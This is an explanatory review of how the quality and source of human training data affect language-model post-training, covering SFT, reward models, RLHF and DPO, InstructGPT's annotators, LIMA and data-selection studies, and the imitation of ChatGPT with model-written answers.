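# How the Quality and Source of Human Data Shape Model Behavior

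## What human data goes into an assistant, and how is its effect measured?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a huge body of general writing. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which will continue almost any passage plausibly without necessarily answering the person who wrote it. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI made from Llama 3.1, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

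Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It uses example answers, comparisons between answers, and records of conversations. People supply much of this data, though models now supply a growing share. These people differ in skill, care and motive, make mistakes, and have habits of phrasing they may not notice. How much of this carries over into the finished assistant is an empirical question. Answering it requires some knowledge of the training, because each stage uses a different kind of data and errors do different damage at each stage.

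### Demonstrations and supervised fine-tuning

Post-training usually starts with demonstrations. A demonstration is a prompt together with an answer for the model to reproduce. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability that the model gives to each token of that answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, training minimizes the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

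Suppose the answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 in turn. The whole answer has a probability of 0.1, so the loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. If training raises the third probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 1.61. Pretraining uses the same formula. Lambert explains that SFT differs in its data and in its use of a mask, which leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write answers rather than questions. The formula doesn't measure quality, so SFT raises the probability of every token in the given answer, including any factual errors or verbal tics.

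A text's closeness to the model's distribution is how probable the text is under the model before the model trains on it. Researchers usually measure this by the starting loss or by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. In the example, the perplexity is about 2.15, roughly as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. Two answers with the same facts can have very different perplexities if one uses phrasing the model would have produced anyway and the other uses an expert's shorthand. Training on text with a higher starting loss changes the model's parameters more, and some of that change may be unrelated to the quality of the answer. When two datasets differ in both quality and closeness, researchers cannot tell which difference mattered by comparing the resulting models.

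### Preference data and the reward model

Preference data records which of two or more answers to the same prompt someone judged better. The practical case for it is that good answers take time to write, and relative judgments of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). The judges are usually annotators, people whom a developer pays to write demonstrations or judge answers.

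From these records developers train a reward model, typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, the score $r$ of an answer. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that an annotator will choose A with probability σ(1), or 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, since it depends only on the difference between them. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the recorded choice. This loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, and its gradient with respect to the scores is about 2.7 times as large for B, the less likely choice.

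Label noise refers to labels that differ from the judgment the data was meant to record. A surprising label may reveal a flaw in the scores or may be an accidental click, and the formula treats both alike. The formula also assumes that a single latent reward underlies everyone's choices and that disagreement is chance variation around it. Two annotators who each independently chose A with a probability of 0.73 would agree only 61% of the time.

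### RLHF and DPO

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the SFT model writes answers to fresh prompts and the reward model scores them. A learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO) in the early work, then makes high-scoring answers more probable. It maximizes the expected score minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and keeps its answers varied. No annotator takes part in this last stage, so the reward model's errors about people's judgments affect the assistant without being corrected.

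Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution of the penalized problem and solved it for the reward, which comes out as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels:

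$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right).$$

Training then directly raises this probability for the recorded choices. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the model's probability of A and halving that of B raises the preference probability to only 0.53, so a single pair can keep changing the model for a long time. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the two methods are equivalent only under an implicit assumption.

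It also matters for DPO how close the training answers are to what the starting model would write. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using answer pairs that the starting model itself produced. When a public dataset comes from a model that is unavailable, they first fine-tune the starting model on the preferred answers to bring it closer to the data.

### InstructGPT as the historical example

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, its base model at the time, into an assistant called InstructGPT. The results are old, but the paper documents its human data unusually well, and many later training recipes start from its three stages.

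OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The researchers tested candidates on how often they flagged the same sensitive text as the researchers did, how closely their rankings of answers matched the researchers' rankings, and how well they wrote answers to delicate prompts. They also asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% for agreement and 6 out of 7 for writing. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, interprets this selection as a sign that the annotators' role was to extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers had no time for. If annotators stand in for the designers, a label that departs from the designers' judgment is label noise, but in a project that seeks a population's range of views, the same label is part of the finding.

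The training data came to fewer than 80,000 prompts.

| Stage | Training prompts | Annotators wrote | Customers wrote | What annotators added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| RLHF | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the reward model was trained on many more comparisons than prompts. Because of cost, most comparisons were judged by only one annotator each, so the training data contains almost no record of disagreement between annotators.

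When the researchers measured agreement, the training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. This counts slightly against the idea that screening makes annotators more consistent, though the test also selected for skills that agreement does not measure. Agreement rates should also be compared with chance. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier project with Scale AI's annotators, reports that its researchers agreed with the annotators on only 38% of sentiment items and 46% of summaries, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

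Annotators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

A modest amount of human data therefore improved a model's answers, as annotators judged them, more than a hundredfold increase in parameters did. GPT-3 was at a disadvantage because it had never been trained to answer, and the small model did not necessarily know more. After plain RLHF, the tuned models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Part of the small model's improvement also came from a larger network, since it learned from a reward model with 6 billion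 parameters.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose labels trained it, since the model may score well only because it has learned their quirks. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this problem. Their second group of annotators preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first. They also trained reward models on labels from four-fifths of the annotators, and the models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the annotators whose labels they were trained on. But all these annotators came from the same vendors, so the results are weak evidence about the public at large.

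### Annotators, users and other models

Training methods have changed a lot since assistants learned from a few dozen contractors. Lambert recalls that soon after ChatGPT's release, a set of about 10,000 human-written examples could be state of the art, but says that large sets of model-written answers now work best on most tasks. Tülu 3, from late 2024, used about a million demonstrations, mostly written by models such as GPT-4o, then about a million preference pairs, then a short run of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. By 2026, several developers were training separate specialist models and combining their skills in one final model by training it on their outputs, which is called distillation.

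An assistant's training data can come from annotators, users or other models. Annotators are paid and follow written instructions. Users write to meet their own needs, and most aren't trying to produce training data. Other models can generate data cheaply and in large quantities, but they pass on what they learned in their own training. A single record often mixes these sources. For example, in InstructGPT's preference data, a customer typically wrote the prompt, a model wrote the answers and an annotator ranked them. "Human data" can therefore mean prompts, answers or judgments, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

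### What an ablation can show

To find out what one ingredient contributes, researchers run an ablation, in which they remove or change that ingredient, retrain, and compare the results. Ouyang and colleagues tested two ways to reverse InstructGPT's losses on public tests. One was to strengthen the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, and the other was to mix some pretraining text into the RLHF stage. When they raised the penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model to a hundred times its default, the losses remained and the reward dropped sharply. Mixing in pretraining text reversed the losses on the two reading tests they used and lowered the reward only slightly, so the improvement came from the text rather than from merely restraining the model.

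The better-known comparison in the same paper, between the SFT model and the finished InstructGPT, is much harder to interpret. InstructGPT adds rankings, new prompts and a different training method all at once, so the gap between the two models reflects only their combined effect.

Even a clean ablation shows a dataset's effect only within the training recipe tested. If two datasets teach the same skill, removing either one may change nothing, even though the model needs at least one of them. Cost also pushes researchers towards small models. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 involved thousands of experiments and evaluations at the 7-billion-parameter scale, and an effect at that size may shrink or grow in a larger model.

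Chance also affects test scores. For Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scores from repeated runs of the same test on the same model had a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.22 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. If each model is tested once, a two-point difference on GPQA is about one standard deviation of the difference between two runs, which is very weak evidence that the models differ. Retraining with another random seed adds more variation. Lambert advises teams to try many learning rates and several seeds and keep the best result. This is sensible for building a model, but it can bias a comparison between datasets if one gets more attempts than the other.

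Answer length is probably the most common confound. Many studies report a win rate, the share of prompts on which one model's answer is judged better than another's. Judges tend to like longer answers, so a dataset of long answers can raise a win rate without improving the content. Lambert describes how preference training makes answers longer and adds headings and lists, and how two automatic tests, AlpacaEval and WildBench, had to correct for length. Correcting for length is also risky, because some of the extra words help. Starling Beta, a March 2024 model, wrote longer answers after preference training and also climbed ten places on Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers.

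AI judges, language models that compare or grade answers in place of people, have their own biases. Lambert notes that preference training produced very large gains on leaderboards with AI judges and much smaller ones on Arena. In one April 2024 paper, a 7-billion-parameter model ranked above GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a result Lambert considers impossible across a comprehensive set of tests. An AI judge might also favor the answer that comes first, or text that resembles its own. The latter is a particular concern for distillation, where the same model may write the training answers and act as the judge.

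Datasets are hard to compare across base models. Lambert thinks the base model largely determines what a light post-training recipe can achieve, so a new dataset will look good on a newer base model whatever its merits. An informative comparison therefore keeps the base model the same, or nearly so. When the Allen Institute for AI updated its small model OLMoE Instruct, it left most of the pretraining alone and revised the post-training, and the average score on a set of benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. The gain shows how much post-training can do, but not which part of the new recipe caused it. The same answers may also suit one base model better than another.

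Finally, quantity often changes along with quality. Filtering 100,000 examples down to the best 10,000 changes both, so the comparison needs a random 10,000 from the same pool as a control. Even sets with equal numbers of examples can differ in how many tokens they contain or how many passes the model makes over them. Ouyang and colleagues faced this problem when they compared their demonstrations with FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. They cut T0 from 96 million examples to about one million to match FLAN. The best FLAN model had trained on 896,000 examples, while the SFT model, trained on the demonstrations, had made 16 passes over fewer than 13,000, or roughly 204,000 in all. FLAN's answers still won only 29.8% of the time against the SFT model's. Since the larger set lost, quantity cannot explain the result. Ouyang and colleagues point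 instead to the mix of tasks, because classification and question answering made up only about 18% of their customers' requests. However, the test prompts came from those same customers, which gave the SFT model some advantage.

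## Can a thousand carefully chosen examples replace a much larger set?

InstructGPT's fine-tuning stage used fewer than 13,000 demonstrations, and many of the open datasets that followed were several times larger. To test how small such a set could be, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model at the time, on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference data or RLHF. Annotators sometimes preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the leading commercial products, and researchers still cite the paper as evidence that a small, carefully chosen set can replace a large one. The models are now several generations old, but later work has continued to test whether so few examples are enough and whether careful selection is the reason.

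### How Zhou and colleagues built and judged LIMA

The researchers wanted varied prompts with answers in one uniform style. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 400 examples, wikiHow supplied 200, and a Reddit forum for short fiction supplied 150. The researchers wrote another 200 answers themselves and took 50 items from a collection of academic language tasks. For Stack Exchange, they started from the highest-scoring questions and kept the top answer only if it scored at least 10. They discarded answers that were under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, used the first person, or referred to other answers. The set came to about 750,000 tokens. Perplexity on held-out text got worse during training while the answers got better, so they chose the final version by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes over the data.

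The test used 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 written by a second group of the researchers. The two groups had been in close contact, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the data reflects some shared assumptions. Annotators compared one answer from LIMA with one from another model, and could say that neither was significantly better. According to the paper's abstract, LIMA's answers were "either equivalent or strictly preferred" to GPT-4's in 43% of cases, including ties. A critical blog post, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, gives the shares of wins and ties separately and estimates how LIMA would have done without ties.

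| Other model | LIMA better | Neither | Other better | LIMA's share with ties dropped | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 67% | 64% |
| OpenAI's DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 56% | 54% |
| Google's Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 44% | 45% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 24% | 29% |

The critic assumes that preferences follow a normal curve and that annotators answer "neither" when the difference is small. The estimate is the share of prompts on which annotators would have picked LIMA if they had to choose. Against GPT-4 it is 29%, slightly higher than the 24% LIMA gets when ties are dropped. When annotators had a clear preference, GPT-4 won about three times as often as LIMA.

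Only the comparison with Alpaca 65B uses the same base model as LIMA. Zhou and colleagues trained Alpaca 65B by fine-tuning LLaMA on the Alpaca set, which has 52,000 demonstrations with answers from an OpenAI model. The comparison is their best evidence that a small set can beat a large one. But LIMA's answers were also much longer, and most were written by people, so the two sets differ in more than their size and how carefully the examples were chosen.

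The critic also objects that Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks. They did test safety, and their training data included 13 examples of refusing harmful requests. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and the researchers did not test the other models on the same prompts. One reader of the post replied that human judgments may be more informative than benchmarks, whose questions can leak into training data. That defense is reasonable for open-ended advice but less convincing for mathematics, where a wrong answer can be well written.

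### Quality, variety and quantity

Zhou and colleagues ran their ablations on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They mostly used sets of 2,000 examples because training a model of that size was less stable with fewer. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded five answers to each test prompt for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 6.

To test quality, the researchers compared a model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers with one trained on an unfiltered sample. The model trained on filtered answers scored about half a point higher. To test variety, they compared training on filtered Stack Exchange with training on wikiHow, where the answers are good but every prompt is a "how to" question. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher, though the researchers note that the two sites may differ in other ways. To test quantity, they trained on up to 16 times as much filtered Stack Exchange data, and the score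 stayed flat.

The flat score is weaker evidence than it seems. The grading instructions reserved the top mark for answers that used headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A model can learn this formatting early, and its score could then level off while it kept improving in other ways. All the extra examples also came from the same source, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of adding new kinds of task. The quality result is hard to interpret too, because the filters selected for length and an impersonal tone as well as for votes.

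A few added examples made a large difference where the original set had a gap. LIMA's 1,000 examples contained only single exchanges, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model stopped following the prompt within three turns. The researchers added 30 dialogues and retrained from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The researchers graded the conversations themselves, and there were only ten, but the change is large. LLaMA could apparently already hold a conversation, but it did so reliably only after training on the 30 dialogues. In another test, six examples with demanding layouts, such as a product page with named sections, were enough for the model to write a marketing plan under the headings a user had asked for.

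### Does elaborate selection beat a simple rule?

Choosing examples by hand is slow, so other researchers tried to automate it. In *AlpaGasus* (2023), Lichang Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to grade Alpaca's 52,000 examples from 1 to 5. They trained on the roughly 9,000 that scored at least 4.5 and reported that the resulting assistant was better than one trained on the full set. Some developers also chose small sets for their own products. Meta preferred tens of thousands of vendor-written examples for Llama 2's chat models, and *Yi* (2024), from the Chinese company 01.AI, describes a set of fewer than 10,000 hand-checked examples. These cases show that a small set can support a usable product, but they aren't controlled comparisons with larger sets.

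Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, used a much cruder rule and kept the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. They trained one copy of Llama 2 7B on this set and another on LIMA's, then had GPT-4 judge the two models' responses. The model trained on long answers won 46.3% of the comparisons and lost 28.3%. It also beat models trained on all of Alpaca or on the 1,000 examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo had graded highest. GPT-3.5 Turbo had given most of the long answers a score of only 3.5, so AlpaGasus's filter would have removed them.

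The judge's bias towards length doesn't by itself explain the win over LIMA, because LIMA's model wrote answers of about the same length. Zhao and colleagues also asked people to compare their model with the one trained on all of Alpaca, disregarding length, and their model won 71.0% of 425 judgments. The advantage over LIMA was less consistent. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, the model trained on long answers led LIMA's by 3.16% to 2.74% with Llama 2 7B, but LIMA's led by 5.64% to 4.80% with Llama 2 13B. Neither way of choosing examples is clearly better, but choosing them by length takes no human labor.

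An even simpler rule is to choose examples at random. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested methods in which a language model scores the data without help from a stronger model. They used OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples, and about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs. Almost none of the methods significantly outperformed a random sample. Methods that aimed for variety did better than methods that ranked examples by quality, and filtering by length helped, especially with Llama 3 8B. Xia, Yu and colleagues left out AI judges such as AlpaGasus's because grading so much data would cost too much. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, also found that selection methods often failed to beat random choice consistently across datasets, budgets and tests, and that selecting the data could cost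 more than training on all of it.

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later reported an exception. The researchers built a pool of 5.8 million examples from the sources of Tülu 2, an earlier assistant in the Tülu series. Their best method, RDS+, starts with a few dozen to a few hundred sample questions and answers for the target task. It uses the base model's internal states to represent each sample and each training example as a list of numbers, then picks the training examples whose numbers are most similar to those of the samples. The researchers selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tests, trained a separate model on each set and averaged the scores.

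| How they chose 10,000 examples | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| At random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest loss under the base model | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Highest loss given the prompt, relative to loss without it | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Similarity to sample questions (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Choosing the examples furthest from the model's distribution gave the worst result, and a larger pool made it worse still. A larger pool contains more extreme examples, and many of the least likely texts are probably just bad. RDS+ improved with the larger pool because there were more relevant examples to select.

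RDS+ also worked for larger sets. When Ivison and colleagues chose 326,000 examples for all seven tests together, RDS+ averaged 50.9, within 0.1 points of training on the whole pool. A balanced random sample averaged 47.5, and Tülu 2's human-curated mixture averaged 49.5. With the Tülu 3 pool and Llama 3.1 8B, RDS+ scored 76.1, and even a random sample scored higher than the official mixture (74.7 compared with 73.3). The method's advantage depends on good sample questions, and in these runs they resembled the tests. When the researchers took the sample questions from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average on the Tülu 2 pool was still 50.4, but on the Tülu 3 pool it fell to 67.3, well below the random sample's 74.7.

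Random selection does well partly because someone has usually curated the pool already. Tülu's sources were instruction datasets that other researchers had assembled, whereas LIMA's unfiltered sample came from a public website. Removing bad material can therefore help a lot at first, but ranking what remains by a general quality score adds little, and selecting examples by their relevance to the task is more useful.

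### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained their results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If this is true, a small set of examples should be enough. But a small set's success on one test doesn't prove the hypothesis, because the set might be enough for a test of chat and far too small for a test of mathematics.

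For *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from the training set of GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems. The LIMA model got 14.7% of the GSM8K test right and the math model 46.5%, though some of that gap came from the math model having seen the test's format in training. When GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the same questions, using the judging prompt from LIMA, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the math model's 0.24% of the time. The less accurate model won the comparison, so a win rate like the one in LIMA's main study can't show that a thousand examples are enough for mathematics.

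Raghavendra and colleagues also trained base models on growing amounts of data for individual skills. Accuracy $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}.$$

A larger $b$ means slower improvement. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66, so each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by $2^{1/7.66}$, about 1.09. The next table applies the fitted values for the same model to different amounts of data.

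| Skill and training data | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 36% | 48% | 62% (7,500) |
| Python code (StarCoder Self-Align) | 33% | 36% | 40% (10,000) |
| Precise instructions (Conifer) | 46% | 56% | 64% (5,000) |
| Precise instructions (Dolly) | 38% | 43% | 49% (15,000) |

These values come from smooth curves rather than individual test results, and no such curve can continue past 100%. Mathematics scores were still far from their limit at 1,000 examples. Code scores improved much more slowly, though Llama 2 7B's code curve was steeper than the newer base model's, possibly because the newer model had less left to learn from this data. For following precise instructions, the choice of data mattered as much as the amount. Training on 1,000 Conifer examples gave better results than training on 15,000 from Dolly. Conifer's prompts, like those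 in the test, contain many explicit constraints, while Dolly's are mostly plain questions.

The researchers had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. All three researchers did the work at Scale AI, which sells annotated data and so has an interest in the finding that more data helps. But the accuracy scores come from public tests with known answers, and a second math test, written to check for leaked questions, showed a similar trend.

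They also tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training cutoff and fine-tuned the model on a question about each. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 8% to 65%, which is largely memorization. On questions that required a further step of reasoning, its accuracy rose from 12% to 37%. A version that they had first trained on multi-step questions, with no new facts, improved from 27% to 55% on the reasoning questions. A hundred facts do little to refute the claim that models gain their knowledge "almost entirely" in pretraining, but practice in reasoning clearly helped the model use the new facts.

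### Newer tests

Part of this dispute comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a measurable quantity. It is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a score of at least $\delta$ on a task $T$, when the program can use a model's weights $\theta$:

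$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

Under this version of the hypothesis, many tasks need a long program without the model but only a short one with it. The program may contain a prompt, a few changed parameters, or compressed training data for fine-tuning the model. Text to which the model already assigns high probability compresses well. The three-token answer with a probability of 0.1 from the earlier example would take $-\log_2 0.1$, or about 3.3 bits.

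Nobody can compute the minimum, so the researchers built short programs and treated their lengths as upper limits. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following with two open model families, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3. Programs of about 151 kilobytes, the size of one photograph, were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. But base models typically needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best performance, while post-trained models reached the same level with far shorter ones. Raghavendra and colleagues' curves show a similar pattern, in which the first gains take few examples and later gains take many more. This evidence suggests that pretraining puts the ability within reach, but post-training is largely responsible for making it easy to use.

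This measure has a serious limitation for deciding how much data to collect, because it covers only the finished program and not the search that produced it. A developer might need 10,000 examples to find a tiny but effective change to the model, so a task that needs little information may still need a large dataset.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making a behavior the model can already reach more likely from adding one it could not reach before, and argues that SFT can do either if the demonstrations are good enough. LIMA's dialogues seem to have made an existing behavior more likely, since the model could already converse in part. The rising math scores are harder to classify, because the model may be learning new reasoning or becoming more reliable at reasoning it could already do occasionally. More recent sets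 of worked solutions, such as s1 and LIMO, have revived the case for small datasets in mathematics, but they also rely on what the base model can already do.

### Which behaviors need more data?

Format and tone stop improving after relatively few examples. About a hundred were enough for the layout of a math answer, and a few dozen for conversation. Math and precise instruction following kept improving into the thousands of examples, as did code, though code improved more slowly on the stronger base model. Chat win rates are harder to classify. In Ivison and colleagues' balanced random samples, the AlpacaEval score rose from 29.0 with 10,000 examples to 43.2 with 326,000, so either win rates depend on more than format, or random data is an inefficient way to teach format.

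In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2 7B scored 33.9 on GSM8K after training on 10,000 examples chosen for that test, and 35.2 after training on 326,000 examples chosen for all seven tests. With 10,000 random examples it scored about 17. These results suggest that, for a single skill, a small and relevant set can come close to one about thirty times its size. But the researchers chose a separate small set and trained a separate model for each test, whereas an assistant has to learn all of these skills together, along with many that no test covers.

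## Is it better to train on answers written by people or copied from a stronger model?

LIMA beat Alpaca, but their training sets differed in too many ways for the result to show whether people or models write better training answers. Copying a model's answers costs much less than paying annotators to write them, and in early 2023 several open projects copied ChatGPT's answers and claimed to come close to its quality.

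### What ChatGPT's imitators learned

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested those claims with two datasets. The broad one contained about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels. The narrow one contained 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The researchers fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

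About 70 annotators then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the ratings soon leveled off as the training data grew. The broad data also did not raise scores on MMLU, Natural Questions or HumanEval, a coding test, and some scores fell.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
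|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT data | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow data closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger base model and ChatGPT. The test requires an exact match with the reference answer. A model trained to reply in chatty paragraphs may therefore lose points even when its reply contains the right fact, and one trained on short answers may gain points without any increase in factual knowledge.

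The annotators were impressed because the imitations had copied ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the model trained on 150 million tokens and 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged that 57% of the base model's answers had an authoritative tone, and 99% after only 20 million tokens of imitation. In one example, an imitation explained a machine-learning algorithm in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its explanation was entirely wrong while ChatGPT's was mostly correct. The researchers also left coding prompts out of the comparison because the annotators could not reliably check the answers, so a weakness in coding could not have lowered the ratings.

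Larger base models improved the scores much more than extra imitation data did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should work on better base models instead of copying stronger models. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that broad chat data is a poor way to transfer knowledge. They trained only on finished answers from one stronger model, and later developers transferred ability by copying a stronger model's step-by-step reasoning.

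### Comparing human-written and model-written sets

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) trained the same base model, LLaMA 13B, separately on each of 12 public datasets. Some had answers written by people, including Dolly, written by employees of the software company Databricks, Open Assistant, written by volunteers, and FLAN V2, a newer version of the academic FLAN collection. Others had answers from OpenAI's models. The researchers used a version of AlpacaEval in which GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

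| Training data | Source of answers | Examples | Average answer length | MMLU | GSM8K | Code | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 42.3 | 14.5 | 28.6 | |
| Dolly | People | 15,011 | 91 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 31.0 | 13.7 |
| Open Assistant | People | 34,795 | 213 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| FLAN V2 | Academic datasets | 100,000 | 31 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 52,002 | 65 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
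| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 52,002 | 162 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | Various models | 168,864 | 358 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 70.5 |

Whether people or a model wrote the answers explains little of this variation. People wrote both Dolly and Open Assistant, yet the models trained on them differ by 44 points on AlpacaEval. Training on FLAN V2 gave the best MMLU score of any single dataset and the worst chat score. Across all the datasets, AlpacaEval scores correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a model's answers, so models that wrote longer, more varied answers nearly always scored higher.

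The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between answers from two models. GPT4-Alpaca keeps Alpaca's prompts but replaces the answers with GPT-4's. The average over all six of the study's tests rose from 29.0 to 37.6, but most of the gain came from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was also the judge. The average over the other five tests rose by about two points. No two datasets in the study let us compare human and model answers to the same prompts. The research collection that Gudibande and colleagues drew on includes both human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, but they trained only on ChatGPT's.

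Wang and colleagues also combined datasets. Their first mixture had four human-written sets (Dolly, Open Assistant, FLAN V2 and a set of worked reasoning), and their second added GPT4-Alpaca, ShareGPT and a set of model-written code. They named the models trained on the second mixture Tülu. The added data raised the average score from 39.2 to 45.2 for the model with 13 billion parameters, and from 53.6 to 56.7 for the one with 65 billion. Without AlpacaEval, those gains shrink to about 2.9 and 0.1 points. In the larger model, the model-written data improved the code and chat scores but slightly lowered all the others.

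People's judgments were also mixed. Eighteen annotators, all researchers or students, found that the model-written data made answers considerably better. But they found answers from the 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human data acceptable more often than answers from the 7-billion-parameter Tülu, which had the higher AlpacaEval score. An answer can win a comparison by being fuller even if an error makes it unacceptable.

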